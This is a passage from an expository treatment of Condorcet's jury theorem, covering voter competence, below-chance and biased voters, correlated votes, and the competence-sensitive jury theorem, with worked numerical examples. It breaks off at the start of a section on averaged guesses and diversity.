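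Condorcet's assumption still holds, since it concerns only voters' average reliability across true and false propositions. The stronger assumption, that voters are better than chance both when the proposition is true and when it is false, fails. A panel can avoid this problem by asking each expert for a number and taking the median, as Galton did with guesses of an ox's weight, so that nobody has to accept or reject one exact figure.

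Estlund's disjunction problem arises because many options on a ballot are equivalent to a disjunction, a statement of the form "B or C", even when they aren't worded that way. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, where A is correct and voters choose it with probability 0.34 and each of the others with probability 0.33. In a large enough electorate, A wins a three-way plurality vote. If officials instead hold a yes-or-no vote on A, people who prefer B or C vote no, so A loses with about 34 percent, though nobody has changed their mind.

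Estlund's example is the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Asked whether the animal is an elephant, each should probably say no, because what he can feel also fits many other animals. The question has two possible answers, but that is no reason to expect each man to be right half the time. Estlund also points out that a vote on whether to build a bridge leaves open how many lanes it will have and when work will start.

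A vote on whether to halt AI training has the same structure. A "no" vote could mean support for mandatory safety tests, licenses for developers or no regulation at all, so supporters of all three would vote together against a halt. If the question were whether to leave training unregulated, supporters of a halt would join those who want tests or licenses in voting no, and together they might win easily. Whoever words the question can therefore influence the result without changing any voter's mind.

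Estlund concludes that no way of counting the options is more correct than the others, so the assumption that voters do slightly better than chance on a two-option question is not modest. Anyone who relies on a jury theorem has to give reasons for expecting that level of competence on the question as worded. His argument does not show that voters fall below it. Whether they do depends on what they know and what kinds of mistakes they make, which cannot be determined from the number of options on the ballot.

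## When voters are worse than chance

On a question with two options, a voter who guesses at random is right half the time. Some voters do worse than that, and adding them to a group tends to make its majority less accurate. If each voter is right with probability 0.49, each picks the wrong option with probability 0.51, so by Condorcet's theorem the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong.

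| Number of voters | Majority accuracy at competence 0.51 | Majority accuracy at competence 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| 10,001 | 0.977 | 0.023 |

The two columns add up to 1 in every row. A gap of two percentage points in competence, which would be hard to measure, determines whether a town of 10,001 voters is almost always right or almost always wrong.

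Under majority rule, a group of below-chance voters is most accurate when it has only one member, because the factor 2p − 1, which determines whether adding two voters helps or harms, is negative. If each voter is right 40 percent of the time, one voter is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three with probability 0.352, and a majority of five with probability 0.317.

When voters are worse than chance, a single voter does better than a larger group only because majority rule counts each vote for the option the voter chose. Someone who is right 40 percent of the time is as informative as someone who is right 60 percent of the time, as long as the listener believes the opposite of what she says. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 at p = 0.6, zero at 0.5 and −0.41 at 0.4, so the best rule counts a below-chance vote for the other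 side.

These weights can favor an option that nobody voted for. Suppose three people with competence 0.6 and one with competence 0.2 all vote for option A. The three have a combined weight of 1.22 and the fourth has a weight of −1.39, so the group should choose B. Likewise, if 101 voters each have a competence of 0.4, the option with fewer votes is correct 98 percent of the time. A group can use these weights only if it knows which of its members are below chance.

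### Condorcet on poorly informed assemblies

Condorcet himself thought that the members of many real assemblies did worse than chance. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, quote him in translation as saying that a very numerous assembly "cannot be composed of very enlightened men". He expected its members to combine ignorance with prejudice on many subjects, and so to be more likely wrong than right. On those subjects, he thought, a larger assembly would run a greater risk of error. He blamed prejudice in particular, because he thought there must be a reason when someone does worse than a random guess.

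Condorcet concluded that a democratic constitution could be dangerous for an unenlightened people, and that pure democracy would suit only a people more enlightened than any in history. He suggested two remedies. A popular assembly could decide only matters of security, liberty and property, where people learn enough from their own interests. On other matters it could elect a smaller, better-informed body, because people who cannot judge a law may still be able to recognize someone who can. Jeremy Waldron, a contributor to the 1989 exchange, objects that the second remedy fails if voters choose representatives who share their prejudices.

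Waldron also points out a tension in Condorcet's argument. Extending the vote adds voters, which helps if they are competent, but it may also lower average competence if the first people to get the vote were better educated. The mathematics doesn't determine which effect is larger. Condorcet's claim about large assemblies is an empirical conjecture, and it may have been truer of France in 1785, when many adults could not read, than of a country with universal schooling.

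Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a similar conclusion in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He thought a majority would probably be wrong if the assembly was poorly informed, the subject was delicate or the truth contradicted established prejudices, and that error became more likely as the assembly grew. He proposed giving assemblies questions within most people's reach and spreading information widely.

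### Where the threshold lies

One half is the threshold only when there are two options. List and Goodin showed that with more options, a voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund (2004) imagine a vote in which the correct option gets 12 percent and each of the others gets 8 percent. If officials eliminate the losing options one at a time, and the supporters of each divide among the remaining options in the same proportions as everyone else, the correct option wins the final round 60 to 40. A competence of 0.12 on this question is therefore comparable to 0.6 on a question with two options.

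A large electorate can still choose wrongly when each voter does better than a random guess. Goodin and Estlund give another example, with four options, in which each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.3, one wrong option with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.15. A random guess would be right only 25 percent of the time, but a large electorate of these voters picks a wrong option.

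Condorcet applied his competence assumption only to what he called elementary questions, which compare two options. Peyre (2017), in *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie*, illustrates why with 100 voters and three candidates, red, blue and purple. Forty voters rank red first, 35 rank blue first, and all 75 rank purple second. The other 25 rank purple first. Asked whether purple is the best, 75 voters say no, but 60 think purple is better than red and 65 think it is better than blue. If voters are better than chance at comparing two candidates, purple is probably the best, and the 75 "no" votes are misleading.

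The threshold also applies to each kind of question separately. Suppose a voter faces 100 yes-or-no questions and has a competence of 0.6 on 90 of them and 0.3 on the other ten, for an average of 0.57. If everyone is like her, a large electorate gets about 90 questions right and nearly all of the other ten wrong. Someone who knew only the average would expect the electorate to get almost every question right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the average her general competence, and 0.6 and 0.3 her specific competence on each kind of question.

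Similarly, Miller's students were competent on average, but their most common answer was wrong on 13 percent of his exam questions. He was testing them on his own course and presumably not trying to trick them, which suggests that some questions mislead a majority even in a class that is competent overall.

### Guessing and shared bias

Many voters know little about the questions they vote on. One vote rarely decides an election, so few people have a selfish reason to study the issues. Political scientists call this *rational ignorance*. Miller argues that poorly informed people often choose correctly anyway, because a little information can be enough to pick the better of two candidates.

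Voters who know nothing may do little harm if they guess at random. Suppose 1,000 people in an electorate of 100,001 know the correct answer and everyone else tosses a coin. The guesses split almost evenly, so the informed 1 percent usually decide the result, and the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. Political scientists call this the *miracle of aggregation*.

The miracle depends on the guesses being unbiased. If the 99,001 uninformed voters each have a competence of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the majority is right only about 0.1 percent of the time, despite the voters who know the answer. This bias could come from something as trivial as a habit of ticking the first name on the ballot, or from a belief that many people share.

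Goodin and Estlund think it is hard to tell in general whether voters are more likely to be wrong than right. It is difficult to see how people who know nothing could do systematically worse than guessing, but voters who rely on the same misleading sources could all make the same mistake.

*Condorcet's Jury Theorem in Contemporary Epistemic Conditions* blames polarization, ignorance and partisanship for many voters' failure to meet Condorcet's conditions. But partisanship does not always lower majority accuracy. If 40 percent of voters always support one party and another 40 percent always support its rival, the two groups cancel out and the remaining 20 percent decide. Partisans reduce accuracy more if one side is much larger, or if both parties share the same mistaken belief.

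### Caplan's argument about economics

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), argues that voters' errors about economics do not cancel out. His main evidence is a 1996 survey by the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University, which put the same questions to about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates. Caplan found that on many questions the public's answers leaned to one side of the economists' answers, rather than scattering around them as they would if the public were merely ignorant. The public was much more likely to blame high gasoline prices on oil companies' pursuit of profit, while most economists pointed to supply and demand. The public was also more likely to think that trade agreements cost American jobs and that spending on foreign aid was holding back the economy.

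Caplan groups these differences into four biases. He thinks people underestimate the benefits of markets, underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners, value jobs for their own sake rather than for what they produce, and are too pessimistic about the economy. He explains the biases with what he calls *rational irrationality*. A shopper who is wrong about a product suffers for the mistake, but a voter who is wrong about trade loses almost nothing by it, because her vote will almost certainly not change the result. She can therefore keep a false belief that she finds comforting.

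One objection is that economists are not a neutral standard. They earn more than most people and have safer jobs, so they may favor free trade because it benefits them, or they may share an ideology. Caplan tested this by estimating what the public would believe if it had economists' training but kept its own incomes, job security and political views. Most of the gap between economists and the public remained after he controlled for these differences. This is good evidence against explaining the gap by wealth or party, but economists may still learn shared errors during their training.

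Later research gives some support to that worry. In the 2010s, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that competition from Chinese imports had caused lasting job losses in the American regions most exposed to it, which many economists had not expected. The public of 1996 may have been partly right about trade, though the finding concerns particular regions and does not show that trade made the country poorer overall. The finding also came from economists, who changed their views when they saw new data.

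A more basic problem is that Caplan's evidence shows a difference between the average answers of economists and the public, while jury theorems depend on whether voters are more or less than 50 percent likely to be right. Suppose a policy is harmful, and 95 percent of economists and 60 percent of the public recognize this. The public is then biased relative to the economists, but its majority is still right. On questions like the one about gasoline prices, where most of the public disagreed with most economists, the public did worse than chance if the economists were right. The gaps on the other questions show that the public's errors do not cancel out, but not that the majority is wrong.

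### Questions that most people get wrong

Experiments avoid the dispute about economists because the researcher can check the answers. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011), football fans bet more than $20,000 on professional games over a whole season. They bet against a *point spread*, the margin that the stronger team has to exceed for a bet on it to pay off. If the spread is seven points, that team has to win by more than seven.

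Simmons and colleagues used spreads that put favorites at a disadvantage. If a team is likely to win by about four points and the spread is seven, the better bet is on its opponent. Fans still bet on favorites more often than on underdogs, even when they knew that the spreads were unfair to favorites. They seem to have answered the easier question of who would win the game. Their bias grew over the season, and the researchers think this happened because fans credited their wins to good judgment and so trusted their intuitions more.

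When the researchers asked fans to estimate the difference in points instead of choosing a side, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The fans who misjudged the bets therefore had useful knowledge about the games that their yes-or-no answers did not show. This complicates Caplan's explanation, because these people had money at stake and still made the same mistake. *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* lists several other studies in which people stuck with an intuitive option despite having information against it.

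A group might hope to avoid such errors by listening to its most confident members. The psychologist Asher Koriat tested this idea in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012). In the first study, 40 undergraduates at the University of Haifa each made two-option judgments alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired them only in the analysis, taking the more confident member's answer to each question. This rule did better than the better member of the pair overall, but worse on questions that most participants got wrong.

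Koriat's explanation is that confidence tracks how many other people would give the same answer, not whether the answer is correct. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), he had already found that people answering general-knowledge questions were more confident when they were right if most people answered the question correctly, but more confident when they were wrong if most people answered it incorrectly. Giving extra weight to confident voters therefore helps on questions a majority would probably get right anyway and makes decisions worse on the others.

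These experiments show that crowds can be reliably wrong, but not how often they are, because researchers who study crowd errors look for questions that produce them. Simmons and colleagues, for example, chose spreads that made the intuitive bet a bad one. Miller's 13 percent comes from questions that nobody selected to produce errors, but students taking an exam have studied the subject, and voters often have not.

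### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the correct answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The group then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. The actual "yes" vote is smaller than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

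The method works in general if voters know how the vote would tend to go in each case but not which case they are in. Suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if the city were the capital and 65 percent would say yes if it weren't. The majority says yes either way, so an ordinary majority vote can't distinguish the two cases. Anyone who is unsure which case is true will predict a "yes" vote between 65 and 90 percent. If the city is not the capital, the actual vote is 65 percent, below the average prediction, so the method picks "no". If it is the capital, the actual vote is 90 percent, above the average prediction, so the method picks "yes".

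Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on 490 questions on topics including state capitals, general knowledge, whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer, and the prices of artworks. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than a simple majority vote and about 24 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. The state capital questions suited the method well because they asked whether each state's largest city was its capital. In most states it is not, and some people know that.

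It is less clear how well the method predicts future events. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested it in 2020 in three preregistered studies of football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when they applied it to people who had shown on a test that they knew the subject. It was less successful here than with state capitals, probably because nobody knows the result of next week's game the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

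Another difficulty is that voters in an election care about the result and could lie about their predictions. Someone who wants "no" to win could vote no and predict that almost nobody else will, which would make "no" look more surprisingly popular. If enough people on both sides did this, it would be hard to tell from the predictions what voters expected.

### Would a coin do better?

If a public is below chance on some question, tossing a coin is more accurate than counting its votes. With 10,001 voters at competence 0.49, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time and the coin 50 percent. But someone who knew that the public was below chance should do the opposite of what the majority wants, which is right about 98 percent of the time, so the comparison with a coin is a weaker objection to majority rule than it looks.

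Suppose an official is unsure how competent the voters are, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that competence is 0.51 and a 30 percent chance that it is 0.49. With 10,001 voters, following the majority is right with probability 0.69, doing the opposite with probability 0.31, and flipping a coin with probability 0.5. Following the vote is best if she thinks competence is more likely to be above one half, and reversing it is best if she thinks competence is more likely to be below. The coin ties with them only when she considers the two equally likely. But it guarantees an even chance of being right whatever the voters' competence, which might appeal to someone who mainly wants to avoid being almost certainly wrong.

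Reversing the vote is less useful with more than two options. If there are three options and the official knows the most popular one is wrong, she still has to choose between the other two. A coin toss between them is right half the time, compared with a third of the time for a random choice among all three.

All of this depends on knowing whether the voters' competence is above or below one half, which the vote itself does not reveal. Goodin and Estlund show that if 60 percent of a large electorate votes one way, and the voters are independent and equally competent, their competence must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4, depending on whether the majority is right. They suggest asking which of the two numbers is more believable for that kind of question. A person who generally trusts others' judgment will find 0.7 much more believable than 0.3, but 0.501 hardly more believable than 0.499, so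 she will trust a landslide more than a narrow win.

A landslide can also be suspicious. Goodin and Estlund imagine a racially charged vote that splits 90 to 10 in an electorate that is 90 percent white and 10 percent black. The most likely explanation is that people voted along racial lines. In 1964 the US Senate voted 88 to 2 for the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorized military action in Vietnam. It seems implausible that each senator had a 0.98 chance of being right, or a 0.02 chance. Goodin and Estlund think the senators were relying on President Johnson's fabrications.

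A better guide would be the public's record on similar questions. Football provides such a record because the final score settles every bet within days, but politics rarely does. Landemore, in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, discusses the objection that it is hard to think of politics as prediction when nothing verifies the predictions. Even with a record, someone has to decide which past questions resemble the new one. After Koriat published his results, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, in comments published in *The Psychologist*, asked whether any cues could show in advance which problems the crowd gets wrong. If such cues existed, he noted, a group facing such a problem should follow its least confident member.

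People are also poor judges of when others are biased, because almost everyone can find a prejudice to explain why the majority disagrees with them. Giving the decision to whoever claims to see the public's error, a form of epistocracy, would work only if that person were right about the error more often than the public was right about the question.

An official also could not reverse votes openly for long. If she announced that she would do the opposite of whatever the majority chose on trade policy, voters who wanted a tariff would vote against it, and the policy would again be the one most voters favored.

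## Independence, common causes and the conflict with competence

A large majority can go wrong even if every member is better than chance, because competent voters may all be wrong on the same questions.

### Separate voters with the same sources

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that wants to know, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. It asks a panel of economists, stops them from communicating, and adopts the majority's view. No economist's vote can affect another's, so the votes are *causally independent*, as in a secret ballot. Condorcet's theorem, however, requires *probabilistic* independence, the kind that coin tosses have.

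The government's precautions do not make the economists' votes independent. All the economists read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will miss the recession. The economists may also share a theory, for example that certain credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) rarely change price together. Even the weather could affect many of their votes at once, if it gives them headaches on the day they write their forecasts.

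The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of common cause. Voters share evidence, such as a witness's report. They share ways of thinking, which come from a common language, set of concepts or method. And they share circumstances that have nothing to do with the question but affect how well they judge, such as noise or heat.

Other influences affect only one voter. An economist who argued with her husband at breakfast may judge badly that day, but the argument has no bearing on how her colleagues judge. Private causes like this make individual votes less predictable without making voters err together.

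Common causes usually produce positive correlation, as the shared book did for the two students. Estlund points out that several common causes could cancel out and leave the votes independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that this is possible but consider it extremely rare, especially with many voters.

### How much correlated votes are worth

For two equally competent voters, the correlation r is the probability that the second is right when the first is right, minus the probability that the second is right when the first is wrong. If both have a competence of 0.6 and r is 0.1, the second is right with probability 0.64 when the first is right and 0.54 when the first is wrong. Independent voters have a correlation of 0, and voters who are always right or wrong together have a correlation of 1.

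Correlation makes a group's share of correct votes less predictable. Count each correct vote as 1 and each wrong vote as 0. The variance of one vote, which measures how far it tends to fall from its average, is p(1 − p). For n independent voters, the variance of the share of correct votes is p(1 − p)/n, so it shrinks as the group grows. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

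A group of m independent voters with the same competence has this variance when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the *effective number of votes*. When r is above 0, m approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it.

| Actual voters | Effective votes, r = 0.01 | Effective votes, r = 0.1 | Effective votes, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 50.5 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,001 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
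| 10,001 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in a small committee, but by this measure it makes 10,001 voters equivalent to only ten independent ones.

The formula assumes that every pair of voters is equally correlated. If pairs differ, r is the average over all pairs, which can be tiny even when some voters influence each other strongly. Suppose 10,500 voters form 500 independent circles of 21 friends, with a correlation of 0.5 between friends in the same circle. The effective number of votes is then about 955, and it rises without limit as more circles join. A country that watches one news channel is in a worse position, because every pair of voters shares that source, however large the electorate.

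### Why correlation does not determine majority accuracy

The effective number measures how widely the share of correct votes varies. The majority is right when that share exceeds one half, but the variance alone does not determine how often this happens.

In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Kaniovski (2008) counts patterns of votes to explain why jurors' competence and pairwise correlations do not determine how likely each pattern is. Three jurors can be right or wrong in eight patterns. In larger juries, far more is left undetermined.

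Suppose each of three jurors has a competence of 0.6 and each pair has a correlation of 0.2. If they were independent, their majority would be right with probability 0.648. With the correlation, majority accuracy could be anything from 0.408 to 0.792. At the lower end, all three are right 40.8 percent of the time, and in nearly all the other cases only one is right. At the upper end, it never happens that only one is right, so all three are wrong 20.8 percent of the time and the majority is right otherwise. Positive correlation can therefore make a majority more accurate than it would be with independent jurors, if the errors fall together in a few cases instead of spreading over many.

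Kaniovski fills the gap in two ways. In one, he assumes no dependence among three or more votes beyond the dependence between pairs. Correlation then always lowers the accuracy of a competent jury, in this example to 0.619. In the other, he chooses the probabilities that stay as close as possible to independent voting, and correlation then has no effect on majority accuracy. Someone who measured only competence and pairwise correlations could not tell which of these describes a real jury.

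Kaniovski reports that the political scientist Krishna Ladha had already shown in 1992 that both parts of Condorcet's theorem can hold despite some correlation between votes. They hold if the average correlation is below a limit, which is lower for larger juries. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a jury that fails it may still do well.

In *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026) assume that only correlations between pairs of jurors matter, and recall that a correlated jury can then do worse than a single juror. With three jurors of competence 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5, majority accuracy is 0.576. Their model allows a correlation of at most 2/(n − 1) for n voters, or 0.02 for 101, and they conclude that it suits committees better than electorates.

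They attribute this limit to the requirement that every pair of votes be equally correlated. But if all jurors copy one source, every pair of votes has a correlation of 1, however large the jury is. The limit must come from the assumption that there is no further dependence among three or more votes. That assumption is least plausible when thousands of people share a source.

Some later results are more optimistic. According to the handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, Marcus Pivato has shown that, with suitable voting rules, very large groups can be nearly certain to be right even under some strong forms of dependence. For example, dependence can be strong within circles of friends but harmless overall. Judging whether it is harmless in a particular electorate requires knowing where it comes from.

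### Holding the common causes fixed

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach argued in 1956 that if two things occur together more often than chance would explain, and neither affects the other, they have a common cause. On his view, the correlation disappears once that cause is held fixed. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) gives the example of coughing and tiredness. The two symptoms are correlated in the whole population because flu causes both. If flu is their only common cause, then among people with flu, those who cough are no more likely to be tired than those who don't.

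The same reasoning applies to votes. If we look only at occasions on which the economists have the same figures, theories and weather, one economist's mistake is no further evidence that the figures were misleading, because we have already taken the figures into account. The votes are *conditionally independent*, meaning that they are independent once we hold fixed whatever influences several voters at once.

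Many versions of the jury theorem hold only the correct answer fixed, which removes one source of correlation. In the earlier jury whose members recognized guilt with probability 0.8 and innocence with probability 0.6, one juror's being right makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and so that the other jurors are right too. This effect disappears if we consider only guilty defendants. But the jurors still hear the same witnesses, so their votes remain correlated. To make the votes independent, we must also fix the witnesses' reports and every other common cause.

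We should not fix the private causes as well. If we specified how each juror slept and which moments of the trial she missed, little about her vote would be left to chance, and it would make no sense to speak of her probability of being right.

### The conflict between the two premises

Dietrich starts from a tempting argument for the two premises of Condorcet's theorem, competence and independence. Several judges must decide whether to convict a defendant. Each may well be wrong in a particular trial, but trials with very misleading evidence are exceptions, so each judge is competent in the sense of being right more than half the time over many trials. The judges are also independent, on this argument, because once the evidence is given, nothing remains that could make one judge's error a sign of another's.

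The competence and independence assumptions are both reasonable, but competence here is about a trial drawn at random from many, while independence is about one particular trial. The theorem needs both to hold in the same sense.

If we fix the evidence and circumstances of one particular trial, the votes become independent, but nobody can tell whether the judges are competent. If the evidence strongly suggests guilt, nearly all of them will predictably convict, so their competence on this trial is close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if he is innocent. An observer cannot tell which without knowing whether he is guilty, which is what the judges are trying to decide. In an example from the handbook chapter, an innocent man looks exactly like the murderer in a security camera recording. A juror would probably get this case right only by not paying attention to the recording.

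If we mean trials in general, competence is plausible again, but independence fails. In Dietrich's example, we learn that the correct answer is "convict" and that 99 of the first 100 voters said "acquit". The evidence was probably misleading, so the remaining voter probably said "acquit" too. If the votes were independent, we could learn nothing about that voter from the other 99 errors.

| What we hold fixed | Are the votes independent? | Are voters better than chance? |
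|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Plausibly, on average |
| The correct answer | No, because voters still share evidence | Plausibly, for each answer |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Yes | Not in misleading cases |

No row has a favorable answer in both columns. The two premises are still logically compatible, because both would hold if shared evidence never made voters more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich claims that this condition rarely holds in realistic decisions.

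Good reasoning does not remove the conflict. If voters share all the evidence and draw the same conclusion from it, a million of them are exactly as accurate as one. Given that evidence, each voter's probability of being right is either one or zero.

### A jury theorem with a ceiling

Dietrich and Spiekermann keep conditional independence and weaken the assumption about competence. Voters may do worse than chance in some cases, provided they do better than chance by the same amount at least as often. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition *tendency to competence* and the result the *competence-sensitive jury theorem*.

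If the condition holds, and all voters are equally competent in any given case, majority accuracy never falls as voters join in pairs. It approaches

P(competence above 1/2) + ½ × P(competence exactly 1/2)

This limit follows from applying the law of large numbers to each case separately. If competence is above one half in 70 percent of cases, below it in 20 percent and exactly one half in 10 percent, majority accuracy approaches 75 percent.

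Suppose voters are right with probability 0.7 in 80 percent of cases and 0.3 in the other 20 percent, the misleading cases. Their average competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If their votes were independent with this average competence, a majority of 101 voters would be right 99 percent of the time, but the true figure is about 80 percent.

| Number of voters | Accuracy if voters were independent at 0.62 | Actual accuracy |
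|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 21 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With 101 voters, the majority is almost always right in ordinary cases and almost always wrong in misleading ones, so its accuracy is about equal to the share of ordinary cases. The first 21 voters provide about nine tenths of the possible gain in accuracy, and adding a million more provides only the remaining tenth.

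In the proof of Condorcet's theorem, adding two voters changes majority accuracy by (2p − 1) × K, where K depends on p only through the product p(1 − p). This product is 0.21 at both p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, so two extra voters raise accuracy in an ordinary case by as much as they lower it in a misleading one. When two voters join a single voter, the change is 0.084 in either direction. Because ordinary cases are four times as common, the net gain is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.084, or about 0.05. The same argument works for every pair of competence levels equally far from one half, which is why tendency to competence is defined by comparing such pairs.

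If that condition fails, a larger group can be less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe economists who are right with probability 0.99 on easy questions and 0.49 on difficult ones, with both kinds equally common. On average, each economist is right 74 percent of the time. A majority of 101 is right about 71 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 only 51 percent, because extra votes hardly help on the easy questions and make the majority almost certain to be wrong on the difficult ones. The condition fails because competence is 0.49 on half the questions and never 0.51.

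Condorcet's claim that larger groups do better holds under weaker assumptions than he made, but his claim that very large groups are almost certainly right holds only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong in every case. Otherwise, a large group is no more reliable than the evidence and circumstances its members share.

The margin of victory does not reveal the misleading cases either. In the example with competences of 0.7 and 0.3, a group of 101 splits about 71 to 30 at either competence. If the two options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the probability that the majority is right never exceeds 0.8, even after a unanimous vote. Goodin and Estlund trust a landslide because a competence of 0.7 is more believable than one of 0.3. That can show that 0.7 is more common, but not which competence applies to a particular vote.

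The theorem also affects which improvements help large groups. Raising competence in ordinary cases from 0.7 to 0.9 would help a small committee, but the ceiling on group accuracy would stay at 0.8. Halving the share of misleading cases would raise the ceiling to 0.9. If training lifted voters from 0.3 to 0.51 in the misleading cases, the ceiling would disappear, and a group of 10,001 would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education matters more than Condorcet's theorem suggests.

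The example also shows that pairwise correlation isn't enough to predict how accurate a group can be. A second voter is right with probability 0.66 if the first is right and 0.55 if the first is wrong, so the correlation is about 0.11. The effective number of votes therefore can't exceed about nine, however large the group. Nine independent voters at 0.62 would be right 77 percent of the time, which is close to the true ceiling of 80 percent, but other groups with the same average competence and correlation have very different ceilings.

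| Competence in each kind of case | Average competence | Correlation | Accuracy of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 in 72% of cases, 0.88 in 28% | 0.62 | 0.11 | close to 1 |
| 0.70 in 80% of cases, 0.30 in 20% | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.78 in 50% of cases, 0.46 in 50% | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

What matters for a large group is how often voters fall below one half, and the correlation does not show this.

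### When each voter brings fresh evidence

The ceiling on a group's accuracy depends on voters sharing a limited body of evidence, as jurors at a trial do. Extra jurors add only interpretations of what everybody has heard. The ceiling need not apply when each voter produces new evidence, as when many doctors each run their own test on the same patient. If each test is right with probability 0.8 and the tests err independently, the majority of a large enough group of doctors is almost certain to be right.

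The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the only case for near-certainty in very large groups, and as unlikely to occur in pure form. Something about the patient's body could spoil every test. If 3 percent of patients have a condition that makes such tests usually wrong, the doctors' accuracy cannot exceed 97 percent, however many tests they run. A second kind of test, unaffected by the condition, would help more than another thousand of the first kind.

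Political decisions are further from this ideal, because the known facts about a proposed law are limited and may be misleading. A government can sometimes produce new facts, for example by trying out a policy in several towns. This would improve a parliament's accuracy more than adding members who read the same reports.

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to define the correct decision as the one that all the available information justifies. An acquittal would then be correct whenever the evidence is insufficient, even if the defendant did it. Dietrich thinks the claim about very large groups is usually plausible only in this sense. Under this definition, the theorem concerns how well voting combines information scattered among the voters. But a justified verdict can still send an innocent person to prison, so this version does not show how often the group gets the facts right.

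### Whether the new premises can be trusted

One objection is that nobody can list all the common causes of a vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann have a version of their theorem that does not need the list and that generalizes a result Ladha published in 1993. It applies to an observer who has no reason to distinguish one voter from another, so that swapping their names would change none of the probabilities. By a theorem of de Finetti, an infinite sequence of such voters behaves as if chance first drew a level of competence for the case, and each voter then judged independently at that level. The level is the share of correct votes in a very large group. The observer only has to believe that each share above one half is at least as likely as the opposite share below it, for example that 60 percent is at least as likely as 40 percent.

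The theorem's conclusion about group size requires only comparisons between probabilities, but calculating the ceiling on accuracy requires knowing how often cases mislead voters, and no one has that figure for elections. Miller's exams provide a rough comparison. If larger classes had kept missing the same 13 percent of questions, their ceiling would have been about 87 percent.

Tendency to competence is also a very exact condition. If competence in the misleading cases of the main example were 0.35 instead of 0.3, the condition would fail, because 0.65 never occurs. But majority accuracy would rise a little above 0.8 in groups of a few dozen and then fall back to 0.8 in larger ones, a loss of less than half a percentage point. The economists at 0.99 and 0.49 lose far more. Anyone applying the theorem therefore has to consider by how much the condition fails as well as whether it does.

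The most serious doubt about competence is that the cases people vote on may be unusually hard. Dietrich argues that competence is plausible for any natural class of questions, such as all criminal trials, since a person who noticed that she was usually wrong could reverse her judgments. But the cases that reach a vote may not be representative of such a class. Defendants who face overwhelming evidence often plead guilty, so no jury hears their cases, and legislators may settle obvious questions without much of a contest. Suppose that 100 cases include 80 ordinary ones, on which each voter has a competence of 0.7, and 20 misleading ones, on which it is 0.3. If 60 of the ordinary cases never come to a vote, half of the remaining cases are misleading, and a group of any size is right exactly half the time. If even more of the ordinary cases dropped out, adding voters would make the group worse.

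## Whether diversity beats ability

Voters who use the same sources and methods tend to be wrong on the same questions, so a group may gain by recruiting people who think differently. A stronger claim is that such people are worth having even if each is less able than the specialist they replace. Its defenders rely mainly on a formula about averaged guesses, and on a simulation and a theorem by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page.

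### Averaged guesses

Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 30, the group adopts the average, and the true number is 25. The average is 20, which misses by 5, so the group's squared error is 25. The three people miss by 15, 5 and 5. Their squared errors are 225, 25 and 25, or 91.7 on average. The *spread* of the guesses is their average squared distance from the group's own average. Here the squared distances are 100, 0 and 100, so the spread is 66.7. These numbers fit a general formula:

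group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread

25 = 91.7 − 66.7

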